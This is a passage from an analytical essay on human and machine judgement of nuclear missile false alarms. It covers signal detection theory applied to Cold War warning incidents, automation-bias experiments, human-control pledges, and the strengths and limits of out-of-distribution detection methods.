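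Petrov's distrust of the Oko system is an even weaker kind of reason. An officer who knows that a system is unreliable has reason to give its alarm little weight and keep believing what he believed before it sounded. In peacetime, that means believing that nobody is attacking, whether or not the alarm is true.

There is no good evidence in any of the four cases that anyone on duty knew what had produced the report. The officers had a clear idea of what an attack would look like and saw that the reports did not fit it. This ability is useful, but it differs from recognising an unfamiliar condition. Petrov came closest to that when he became suspicious of a reliability reading because it was too high, but this rests on a single account. An officer who judges by the expected pattern of an attack can also dismiss a real attack that has an unusual pattern, a mistake that one who understands the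 fault would not make.

### An officer who always answers "false alarm"

The four correct judgements do not show that people are good at recognising unfamiliar conditions, because an officer who ignored the screens and always answered "false alarm" would also have been right all four times. He would have been right about every other alarm in the nuclear age too, since there has never been a nuclear missile attack.

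Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from radar engineering in the 1950s, separates the two things that are mixed up in such a record. One is sensitivity, meaning how well a person can tell a real signal from a false one. The other is the criterion, meaning how much evidence the person demands before saying "attack". To measure them, an experimenter needs two proportions: the hit rate H, which is the share of real attacks that the person accepts, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of false reports that the person accepts. The usual formulas are:

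sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell attacks from false alarms. A positive c means the person is reluctant to say "attack".

The following three imaginary officers all accept one false report in a hundred.

| Officer | H | F | d′ | c |
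|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no bias | 99% | 1% | 4.65 | 0 |
| Fairly able but reluctant | 50% | 1% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| Unable to tell the difference | 1% | 1% | 0 | 2.33 |

Each of them has a 96 percent chance of getting four false alarms right in a row. They differ only in H, and the four cases contain no information about H.

A few events come closer to a real attack. In March 1980, officers called a Threat Assessment Conference when the possible impact points of a Soviet training launch included part of Oregon. Forden writes that American warning satellites detected every Scud missile Iraq fired during the 1991 Gulf War, and that the warnings went to the Patriot batteries in Israel and Saudi Arabia. So the people who run the American system do sometimes act on warnings. But in the Gulf War they expected Scuds, the missiles were not nuclear, and a false warning would have wasted an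 interceptor or sent people to shelters.

Exercises with simulated attacks could in principle supply the missing hit rate, but the crews usually know that they are in an exercise. A fair test would have to feed false data into both the sensors and the display without telling anyone, and no government would be wise to try it. The 1979 accident was half of such a test, because the display showed a realistic, unannounced attack while the sensors still gave correct readings.

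### Why the officers demanded so much evidence

A reluctant officer is not necessarily a bad one. Under the theory, a person who wants to keep the expected damage low should say "attack" only when

P(reading if attack) / P(reading if no attack) > [P(no attack) / P(attack)] × [cost of a wrong yes / cost of a wrong no]

The left side measures how strongly the reading points to an attack. The right side is the threshold, which is higher when attacks are rarer and when mistaking a false alarm for an attack would do more harm.

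Attacks were rarer than alarms. Hart and Goldwater report that in 1979 American duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences and 78 on possible threats to North America. In the first six months of 1980 they held 2,159 and 69. Routine conferences rose from about four to twelve a day, and those on possible threats from about three to more than five every two weeks. An officer who took part in many of these would have had a great deal of experience suggesting that the next one was not the start of a war.

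Suppose an officer in calm times puts the chance of a real attack behind a serious alarm at one in 10,000. If the display he sees is 100 times more likely to appear in an attack than in a malfunction, the chance rises to about 1 percent, and he is right to doubt the alarm. In a severe crisis he might start from one in 100, and the same display would then raise the chance to about 50 percent, even though his eyesight and training are the same.

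The harm from wrongly dismissing a warning also varied. According to Podvig, the Soviet leadership would wait for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch, so an officer at Serpukhov-15 who mistakenly rejected a real attack would have lost his side some minutes of preparation but not its ability to retaliate. The United States could not leave its bombers on the ground that long. Wainstein and colleagues point out that the air force could launch bombers on an ambiguous warning and call them back, which it could not do with missiles. So it made sense for SAC to start bomber engines on weak evidence, and for everyone to require very strong evidence before launching missiles.

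The score of four out of four depends on what counts as a correct judgement. People got all four cases right in the sense that nobody fired a nuclear weapon. But 1979 was a mistake if the test is whether anyone took military action because of a false report, since fighters and the president's airborne command post took off. In 1995, the Russian radar crew at first passed on a report of an unidentified missile and left the judgement to others, rather than rejecting it themselves.

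People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, much as security staff screen luggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Wolfe and Van Wert later traced most of this effect to people's criterion for reporting a target, which becomes stricter when targets are rare, while their ability to see one hardly changes. A warning officer has never seen a real attack, but he also has colleagues, several sensors and much more reason to care. The 30 percent figure therefore cannot be applied to NORAD, but long experience of false alarms probably makes officers less willing to report an attack too.

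Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me", according to the National Security Archive. Forden writes that many officers took the alarm of June 1980 less seriously than the one seven months before. They had good reason to, because the numbers on the screens made no sense. But if they did so partly because the previous alarm had been false, they were moving towards dismissing every alarm.

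### How much four cases can establish

Even the false-alarm rate remains very uncertain. Let p be the probability that the people on duty wrongly accept a false alarm. If the cases are independent, the probability of four correct rejections is (1 − p)⁴. The highest p that four successes leave open at the usual 95 percent confidence is the one for which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

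Four correct judgements out of four are therefore compatible with officers who accept just over half of all false alarms as real. Showing with the same confidence that this error rate is below 1 percent would require 299 cases without an error.

NORAD held 147 conferences on possible threats between January 1979 and June 1980. If each counts as a trial, and nobody wrongly concluded in any of them that an attack was under way, the upper limit on the rate of such errors falls to about 2 percent. This is a much better reason to trust duty officers than the four famous cases, but it overstates what the officers proved. The trials are far from independent, because the same people and sensors appear repeatedly, and many were probably easy. An officer who always answered "false alarm" would also have been right all 147 times. The conferences took place in one country over 18 months, and nothing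 comparable has been published for the Soviet Union.

### Which cases become famous

Writers chose these four cases because each makes a good story, with the moon, a wrong tape, a lone officer or a president's briefcase in it, so they are not a random sample of false alarms. The false alarm of 3 October 1979 has no such detail and is little known. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that it had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained. Officers settled it partly by waiting for the predicted impact time to pass, so including it would make the human record look less impressive, although the record would still contain no disasters.

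The record is also selected in a more severe way, because few people would be writing about the reliability of duty officers if one had accepted a false alarm and a nuclear war had followed. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call this kind of bias an "anthropic shadow". Its effect here is limited, because one officer's error would rarely have been enough to start a war. Officers could make smaller mistakes that still left a record, and some did. In January 1978, for example, the Soviet training-data alarm reached the General Staff before the early-warning army cancelled it.

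### Calm years and tense ones

Political conditions also helped the officers judge correctly in at least two of the cases. Wright attributes the scepticism of November 1979 to low tension between the superpowers, and in January 1995 Russia and the United States were on better terms than at almost any time since 1945. Borning argues that officers would be less ready to blame a warning on computer error in a period of great tension. He adds that, as far as the public knows, the two countries' systems have never been on high alert at the same time, so nobody has seen how people and machines behave under those conditions.

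Borning takes an example from Paul Bracken, a specialist in nuclear command. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American headquarters in Europe received four reports within hours: unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and the Soviet fleet passing through the Dardanelles. Each report would have seemed minor in a quiet week, but together they looked like the start of a war. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that they would set off NATO's war plan, which then meant an all-out nuclear attack. The jets were actually a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a planned exercise.

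Petrov is the main counterexample, because he rejected a warning at one of the tensest times of the Cold War. Of the four cases, his is the best evidence that a person can judge a computer's warning to be false even when political tension makes an attack seem more likely.

There were also false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis, which stayed almost unknown for decades. Scott Sagan describes one in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). On the morning of 28 October 1962, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to land near Tampa, Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. NORAD established that the report was false only when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. Nobody acted rashly, but the operators had accepted the wrong identification,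 and the officers above them had not discovered the error before then. A single missile left little to decide before it landed, and a simulated attack by several hundred that morning would have been a much more severe test.

### Crews that accepted a wrong identification

Outside nuclear warning, people have sometimes faced an ambiguous contact, expected an attack and fired. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. According to Chatham House, the mistake began when the airliner, off course, crossed the path of an American reconnaissance aircraft that was flying near Kamchatka to observe a Soviet missile test. The radar operators lost the reconnaissance aircraft and picked up the airliner, a Boeing 747, in its place. Both aircraft had four engines. The fighter pilot reported that the intruder had flashing lights, which a spy plane on a secret mission would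 not show, but the controllers on the ground attached no significance to it.

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had far better equipment. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards it. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes shot it down and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members had identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship, but the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded it climbing steadily and sending a civilian code. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, blamed stress and what he called scenario fulfilment, in which the men fitted the data to the attack they expected. The captain of a nearby frigate, who had the same aircraft on his radar, had concluded that it was no threat.

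On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado bomber and killed both airmen after its software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. Ten days later a Patriot destroyed an American F/A-18, which the software had classified as a ballistic missile, and killed the pilot. In both cases the software made the first mistake, and the crews had very little time to check. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more control.

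Unlike the nuclear record, the Patriot record includes real attacks. The batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion and, by the Board's account, missed none. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same weeks, so the rate of mistaken shots per sortie was tiny, but those shots killed three airmen. Patriot crews had set a low threshold for firing because a missed warhead could kill hundreds of soldiers.

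The shootdowns make it hard to believe that trained people are generally good at seeing through a false identification. On the Vincennes, the correct data were on the ship and the crew misread them. The shootdowns can't provide an error rate for nuclear warning, because they are as hand-picked as the four false alarms, and deciding within a minute whether to fire at an aircraft has little in common with a telephone conference of generals. The clearest difference between these crews and the officers of 1979 is that the crews were in a war, or thought they were facing an intruder, and had only minutes or seconds to decide. Their different decisions are what we would expect if the criterion changes with the situation while sensitivity stays the same.

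### Experiments on trust in automated advice

The laboratory evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice when other available information contradicts it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an early experiment in which students flew a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges. Some also had a computer that alerted them to events needing attention. When the computer missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those who had only the gauges. When it gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, about 65 percent of responses followed the instruction.

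Horowitz and Kahn (2024) set a task closer to the one the Vincennes crew faced. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify military aircraft in pictures. Participants gave a first answer, and some then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was, and recorded who switched.

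People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to follow it too readily, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. People also deferred more when the researchers described the adviser as highly competent. These results fit Petrov, who knew both the programs and their faults, and suggest that an officer with a short course in the software might be more dangerous than one with none. However, the participants are a poor stand-in for duty officers because they were members of the public looking at photographs, with no career or country at stake.

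More recent work has tested professionals. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained in AI, including how to assess its output. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85 percent. After adjustment the gap was 14 percentage points. The study is small and medical, but the doctors had expertise, relevant training and more time than Petrov, and the false advice still led them towards the wrong answer.

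These tasks differ from a missile alarm because a doctor or a student has no particular reason to think the computer's answer absurd. A report that a superpower has started a nuclear war on an ordinary Friday is absurd, so people resist it. The experiments suggest that this resistance would shrink as the report became more believable or the software more accurate. Operators would get very little practice at doubting a program that was wrong once in ten years.

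### The argument for keeping people in control

Supporters of human control often begin with Petrov. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, opens *Army of None* (2018) with him and asks what a machine would have done in his place. Chatham House concludes from his case that people must continue to oversee warning systems as automation grows, and that commanders should encourage officers to think creatively about the computer's output. It accepts that programmers could build in some of Petrov's knowledge, such as the number of missiles to expect, but doubts that they could foresee every situation.

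Governments have made related promises. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it that year in a similar statement to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A posture review expresses the policy of the administration that issues it, but in December 2024 Congress wrote into the annual defence act that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join the 2022 statement or the Lima one. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks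 of AI in nuclear command. The United States and Russia were among those that voted against it.

These were the main public commitments as of late 2026, and none is a treaty. The American and European wording covers "informing" a decision, which should include assessing a warning. The sentence agreed in Lima covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a state could comply with it while letting a program determine on its own what the president is told.

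A more basic objection is that all of them promise that a human will be present without promising that the human will exercise judgement. The Soviet reserve command post, part of a system called Perimeter, also had people in it. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair was uneasy that so few people would hold the launch order amid so much automation. Their task was to confirm that the conditions for a launch were met, which left them little room to ask whether those conditions made sense.

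Blair, who had also met Petrov, offered another perspective on Chatham House's account. He believed Petrov had not been conditioned to answer warnings by ticking boxes and accepting the computer's assessment as final, which implies that other officers had been. Hart and Goldwater saw the same tension between checklists and judgement in the American command posts. They wrote that a checklist would be very useful under the pressure of a real attack, but they doubted that anyone could write one for every possible scenario, and they asked whether training gave controllers the right balance between following the list and using their own judgement.

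Under SAC's old order, the duty officer had to alert the bomber crews on any indication of an attack. That order would have satisfied a pledge to keep a human in the loop, even though it left the officer nothing to decide.

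## How does a machine check whether its input is unfamiliar, and how well does it work?

In the 1980s, computer scientists used the moonrise of 1960 as an argument against letting computers decide whether an attack was under way. Thompson's *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* responded to hopes that expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, could judge a warning faster than people can. Such rules cover only the circumstances their designers thought of. Thompson argued that nobody can list every circumstance in advance for something as complicated as a missile warning, so unforeseen events like the moonrise will always occur.

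He gave the example of a billing program that charges customers for all the units they have not yet paid for. When a customer has used nothing, the program follows its rule and sends a bill for £0.00. A company can apologise and add a rule, but a country cannot correct a mistaken missile launch that way. Simulated tests do not remove the problem, because their writers can only include circumstances they have thought of.

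Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that even a mathematical proof leaves this gap. Program verification proves that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what it should do. Suppose the specification asks for two numbers whose product is 14. A program that answers 1 and 14 meets it, although the programmer wanted 2 and 7. If the programmer then rules out the number 1, the program can answer −1 and −14 and still be "correct".

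A proof checks the program against the specification, and both are based on the same simplified model of the world. The proof does not check that model against the world, so Smith saw no reason to think a proof would have revealed the problem with the moon. Borning agreed, and both men wanted to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". The blogger egdaylight quotes a later version of the argument by Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, who traced "virtually all accidents involving software" to unsafe requirements.

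These arguments are convincing against the claim that a warning program is infallible. Thompson also claimed that reliable automatic launch on warning would never be possible. That does not follow from a program's incomplete list of circumstances, because people cannot list every circumstance either. Smith accepted this, as he thought all reasoning depends on partial models. He was as uneasy about a person deciding within seconds to destroy Europe as about a computer doing so, and he suggested slowing the weapons down by treaty. Thompson proposed human supervision, which helps only if people handle unlisted circumstances better than programs do.

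Borning complains that a computer system will typically not indicate when it has exceeded its limits. A novelty check can try to supply that signal. This partly answers Thompson, because designers no longer have to list each unfamiliar case in advance, such as the moon in 1960. They still have to choose what to measure and what to count as ordinary, so Smith's gap between model and world remains.

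### Five ways to score an input

Most novelty checks work with a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. A typical classifier reduces each input to a list of numbers called features and uses these to calculate a raw score for each class. The novelty check uses either the raw scores or the features.

A hypothetical classifier sorts radar tracks into missiles and satellites using two features, a and b. Its raw score is 2a for "missile" and 2b for "satellite". In its training data, the missiles cluster around (3, 1) and the satellites around (1, 3), and each feature has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. Two new tracks arrive, an ordinary one at (3.2, 1.2) and a strange one at (1, −1), far from both clusters.

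The simplest check uses the highest class probability. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the raw scores, then

highest class probability = largest exp(f) / [exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …]

A low value suggests that the input is unfamiliar. But the formula depends only on the differences between raw scores, so an input with very low scores for every class can still produce a confident answer.

The energy score keeps the information about how high the raw scores are:

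energy = −log [exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …]

Familiar inputs usually produce at least one high raw score and therefore a low energy, so a high energy suggests novelty.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead. It measures how far an input lies from the centre of the closest class, relative to how widely the training examples spread in each direction:

D = smallest √[(x − μ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of features, μ is the centre of a class, and V is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary, individually and together. In the example, D is the ordinary distance divided by 0.5.

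A related check measures the distance from x to its nearest training example. Using the tenth or fiftieth nearest instead keeps one odd example from deciding the result. Neither version assumes that each class forms a single round or oval cluster. Suppose the training example closest to both new tracks is at (3, 1).

A conformal p-value converts any of these scores into a statement about how rare it is. The engineers set aside n familiar examples that they did not use for training, called the calibration set, and score them. For a new input with novelty score s,

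p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

With 99 calibration examples, the strange track gets a p-value of 1/100 if none of them scores as high. If the features follow normal curves, about 84 of the 99 should score at least as high as the ordinary track, which gives it a p-value of about 85/100.

| Score | Ordinary track | Strange track |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores (missile, satellite) | 6.4 and 2.4 | 2 and −2 |
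| Highest class probability | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Energy | −6.42 | −2.02 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.57 | 5.66 |
| Distance to nearest training example | 0.28 | 2.83 |
| Conformal p-value, using Mahalanobis distance | 0.85 | 0.01 |

The highest class probability cannot separate the two tracks, because the gap between the raw scores is 4 in both cases. The classifier would report the strange track as a missile with 98 percent confidence. The other measures separate the tracks easily, but the example was designed so that they would. With real data, a strange input might land in the middle of a cluster.

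The conformal p-value is the only one of the five with a guarantee. If the check flags every input with p at or below 0.01, it will flag on average no more than one familiar input in a hundred. The guarantee assumes that new familiar inputs come from the same conditions as the calibration set, and it does not cover how many unfamiliar inputs the check will catch. With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one false flag in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 examples.

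### What a threshold costs

Every score needs a threshold. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) gives the general rule, which accepts an input as familiar if its score is at least λ and flags it otherwise. The paper's scores are higher for familiar inputs, so raising λ catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more familiar ones. If scores are higher for unfamiliar inputs, the rule is reversed and high scores are flagged.

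Suppose a good detector's novelty scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 for familiar inputs and 3 for novel ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If it scores one random familiar input and one random novel input, the novel one gets the higher score 98 percent of the time. Researchers call this proportion the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

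The table shows what different thresholds would mean for a check that scores one satellite image every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day.

| Threshold | Familiar inputs flagged | False flags per day | Novel inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 432 | 9% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 86 | 25% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 9 | 54% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | about 1 | 76% |

A check with an AUROC of 0.98 would therefore miss three-quarters of unfamiliar inputs if the command post could tolerate only one false flag a day. Engineers could reduce the number of false flags by running the check only when the warning software reports a launch. But they would then have to calibrate it on earlier false launch reports, which are much scarcer than ordinary images.

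Routine operation quickly exposes problems like the false alarm caused by the moon, as Borning pointed out, but it does not show how a system behaves under high alert. Similarly, if a machine's record of ordinary input comes from quiet years, the unusual flights and exercises of a crisis may set off many flags when officers have the least time to investigate them.

### Results on photographs and text

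Researchers usually test novelty checks, called out-of-distribution detectors, on photographs. They train a classifier on one collection, then test whether the detector can tell new pictures of the same kind from pictures of things not in the collection.

Krumpl and colleagues ran one of the largest recent comparisons. They took 56 versions of the image classifier ResNet-50, which various groups had trained in different ways on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They tested each version with 21 novelty checks on eight sets of unfamiliar pictures. Some sets showed objects similar to those in ImageNet, while others contained plants and animals, textures, handwritten digits or artificial images that imitate problems such as a failing sensor.

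No check was best for every classifier. More accurate classifiers tended to be better at detecting novelty, as many researchers had assumed, but only up to about 76 percent accuracy, the level of the original ResNet-50. The correlation between accuracy and novelty detection was 0.38 up to that level and −0.08 above it. The researchers describe this as a decline, but a correlation so close to zero mainly shows that further gains in accuracy did not help.

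They attribute the change to training techniques such as blending two photographs into one, which improve accuracy but push the features closer together, so that familiar and novel pictures overlap more. Checks that rely on the classifier's outputs worsened more than checks based on distances or other statistics of the features. A warning agency that updated its classifier could therefore weaken its novelty check without noticing. The comparison may also overstate how well some of the checks work, because the researchers tuned their settings on a sample that included unfamiliar pictures. A real warning system would have no examples of the next unfamiliar event to tune on.

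Error rates at a fixed threshold are more useful than correlations for judging a warning system. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report them for 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They set each threshold so that the check passed 95 percent of familiar pictures and wrongly flagged the other 5 percent. At those thresholds, checks based on class probabilities or raw scores, including the energy score, accepted on average more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar pictures as familiar.

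Researchers call this figure the "false positive rate", which is confusing because the "positives" in these tests are familiar inputs. A false positive is therefore an unfamiliar input that the machine fails to flag, rather than a familiar one flagged by mistake.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Type of check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Several picture sets | Probabilities and raw scores | More than 60% missed |
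| ImageNet photographs | Striped textures | Probabilities and raw scores | About the same as guessing |
| ImageNet photographs that fit several labels | Objects not in ImageNet | Probabilities and raw scores | AUROC about 0.6 |
| Aeroplanes, cats and trucks | Dogs | Mahalanobis distance | AUROC 0.537 |
| Sentence pairs from MultiNLI | Sentence pairs from SNLI | Probabilities and raw scores | More than 95% missed |
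| Sentence pairs from MultiNLI | Text pairs from QNLI | Probabilities and raw scores | More than 92% missed |

The language results are about as poor as chance, since a program that flagged 5 percent of inputs at random would also miss 95 percent. These misses could be harmless, though, because MultiNLI and SNLI both test whether one sentence follows from another, and a classifier trained on one may answer many questions from the other correctly.

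In 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using a classifier's highest class probability as a baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and more elaborate scores followed within a few years. According to Li and colleagues, the baseline still tends to match the best methods, even on the more sophisticated benchmarks. After ten years of work, researchers have many new scores but no dependable way to detect novelty in general.

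It is hard to say what these rates imply for missile warning, because neither group tested radar tracks or satellite infrared images. Radar should be easier to check, since it provides a few physical measurements, such as speed and height, that are much easier to interpret than the features of a photograph. But warning agencies have no training data from a real nuclear attack, and they would need a far lower rate of false flags than 5 percent.

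### Do the scores measure novelty at all?

Li and colleagues think that better scores will not solve the problem, because the checks do not directly measure whether the input came from a different source than the training data. Instead, checks based on class probabilities measure whether the choice of label is uncertain, and checks based on features measure whether the input's features are unusual.

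In the experiment with dogs, the classifier had learned to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks with about 95 percent accuracy. Its training did not require it to distinguish cats from dogs, so dogs produced nearly the same features as cats and a distance check could not tell them apart. The opposite error occurs with photographs that show several objects. The classifier is rightly uncertain which object to name, and the check flags a familiar kind of picture as unfamiliar.

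To find out how much of the error a better score could remove, Li and colleagues trained a separate program on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, an advantage that no real novelty check has. The program's error still stayed above 5 percent, even with features from a very large classifier trained on pictures from across the internet. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because their program could only draw a flat boundary between the two groups and a more flexible boundary might have separated them better.

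They also found that only some features help detect a given kind of novelty. Keeping only the most useful ones improved the Mahalanobis check by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that helped with one set of unfamiliar pictures made the check worse on others, so engineers would need to know what kind of novelty to expect.

Training the classifier on examples of unfamiliar inputs has the same problem. Li and colleagues trained one to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Like Thompson's list, the training examples are incomplete, so the check works best on inputs that resemble them.

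A related method trains the classifier to be unsure about a large collection of strange pictures. This improved detection of unfamiliar pictures on most tests but reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered versions of familiar ones, such as noisy copies. In a warning system, the lost accuracy would outweigh the better detection, because sensor noise is common and officers still need the right answer when it occurs.

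Another approach is to model the familiar data directly and flag anything improbable. Li and colleagues object that the chance that an input is novel depends on two probabilities:

P(novel given x) is proportional to P(x if novel) / P(x if familiar)

The training data help to estimate only the denominator. Suppose that familiar readings follow a normal curve centred on 0, and novel ones a similar curve centred on 2. A program with a perfect model of the familiar readings would flag very low readings as well as very high ones, although the novel readings are mostly high. A program that wrongly placed the centre of the familiar readings far below 0 would detect these novelties better, but it would do much worse if the next novelties were centred on −2.

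One reply to Li and colleagues is that operators need to know whether they can trust a classification, and may not need to know whether the input comes from a different source. If the program correctly classifies a missile from a new factory, flagging the missile as novel only causes delay, so a measure of the classifier's uncertainty may be more relevant. Li and colleagues partly concede this when they say that many applications should handle mild changes gracefully instead of flagging them. But the reply does not help with a cat-and-dog classifier that confidently labels an aeroplane as a cat, which is the kind of error a novelty check is meant to catch.

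Another answer is that much of their evidence concerns features that a classifier learned for a different purpose. Engineers can instead build a check from measurements they choose themselves, such as an object's speed, range and rate of climb. Such a check would not miss a difference just because the difference didn't matter for the classifier's task. The objection about the missing probability would still apply, and the engineers could still choose the wrong measurements.

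### When detection can be learned

Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that, in several general settings, no program can learn to detect novelty from familiar examples alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) states two of these results. In this work, a problem is "learnable" if a program that sees enough familiar examples will get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error, whatever the novel inputs are.

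One theorem covers the case in which familiar and novel inputs can produce the same reading. Every rule then makes some mistakes, and the theorem proves that a program may also fail to approach the best possible rule, because it cannot learn from familiar examples how often the same reading comes from something novel. The other theorem shows that detection can be unlearnable even if familiar and novel inputs never produce the same reading. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and a novel input could fall into one of them, very close to a familiar input.

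*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends the negative result about gaps to programs that can use any rule and any number of examples. But it also shows that detection becomes learnable if every novel input lies more than some minimum distance τ from all familiar ones. Under this condition, the paper's procedure amounts to the nearest-example check with τ as its threshold. It accepts an input that lies within τ of a training example and flags any other. It never misses a novel input, and its false flags become rarer as the training examples cover the familiar inputs more densely.

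If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, the engineers can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough. If those inputs are spread evenly over a region ten times as wide as τ in every direction, covering it takes on the order of a hundred examples when each input has two measurements, but about ten billion when each has ten. Real data usually fill much less of the available space, which helps explain why novelty checks sometimes work well in practice despite the discouraging theorems.

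This reply is useful for a radar that produces a handful of measurements, but much less useful for a camera that produces thousands. It also depends on novel inputs being far from familiar ones. No collection of familiar examples can confirm that they are, so here too the proof depends on an assumption about the world.

### Checks on other sensors and on where the data came from

All the methods described so far are input-level checks, because they look only at the readings of one sensor or data stream. Thompson thought that one could not identify the cause of such readings without also knowing the context. Consistency checks and provenance checks supply some of that context, and neither needs machine learning.

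A consistency check compares a report with another sensor, with later readings or with physical law. For example, a computer can predict where a coasting object should be ten seconds from now and compare the prediction with the radar's next measurement:

mismatch = |measured position − predicted position| / expected error

If the expected error is 300 metres and the object appears 3,000 metres from its predicted position, the mismatch is 10 times the expected error, and either the measurement or the assumption that the object is coasting is wrong. Smith described an industrial robot that uses the same idea. It reaches for a wheel and uses cameras or force sensors to check whether the wheel is where it should be according to the robot's internal model.

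Part of Thompson's argument does not apply to this kind of check. The designers have to list only the relations that should hold for a good reading, not every possible cause of a bad one, and the laws of motion provide a short list. But a real object that nobody expected will pass the check.

Comparing two sensors also works only if they do not fail together. Borning cites the Browns Ferry nuclear power station in Alabama, where a fire in a single cable tray in 1975 disabled many of the backup systems meant to protect the reactor. He concluded that people should distrust very low failure probabilities calculated by assuming that systems are independent. He also worried that data fusion, in which a computer merges the reports of many sensors into one picture, leaves people less time to check the results.

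A provenance check determines whether data came from a live sensor or from a test, a simulation or a fault. The simplest method labels every message with its source and marks test data as such. A stronger method uses a secret key. The sensor's computer calculates a code from each message and the key, and the receiving computer rejects any message whose code does not match. A test computer without the key cannot produce an acceptable message. The check fails if someone feeds simulated data into the sensor's computer before it calculates the code, or sends test data with the wrong label.

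Simpler codes, such as the cyclic redundancy check that NORAD added after the failures of June 1980, detect only accidental damage to a message in transit. Borning called it a "grave oversight" that NORAD's missile messages had no such check before then, although the methods were standard.

Each added check is also another piece of equipment or software that can fail. The first space shuttle carried four main flight computers running the same program, with a fifth as a backup. According to Borning, a software problem delayed its first launch at the last minute. A programmer's fix for an earlier timing fault had created a 1-in-67 chance that the computers would be out of step when the crew switched them on. The problem arose from the extra complexity of the redundant computers, which were meant to make the shuttle more reliable.

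## Would a machine novelty check have caught the four false alarms?

Anyone who knows what caused the four false alarms could design a program that catches all of them. Comparing radar echoes with moonrise times would have exposed the 1960 false alarm, but nobody thought of this check until after the moon had triggered the alarm. A fair comparison must assume only what the engineers could have known beforehand.

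### The rules of the comparison

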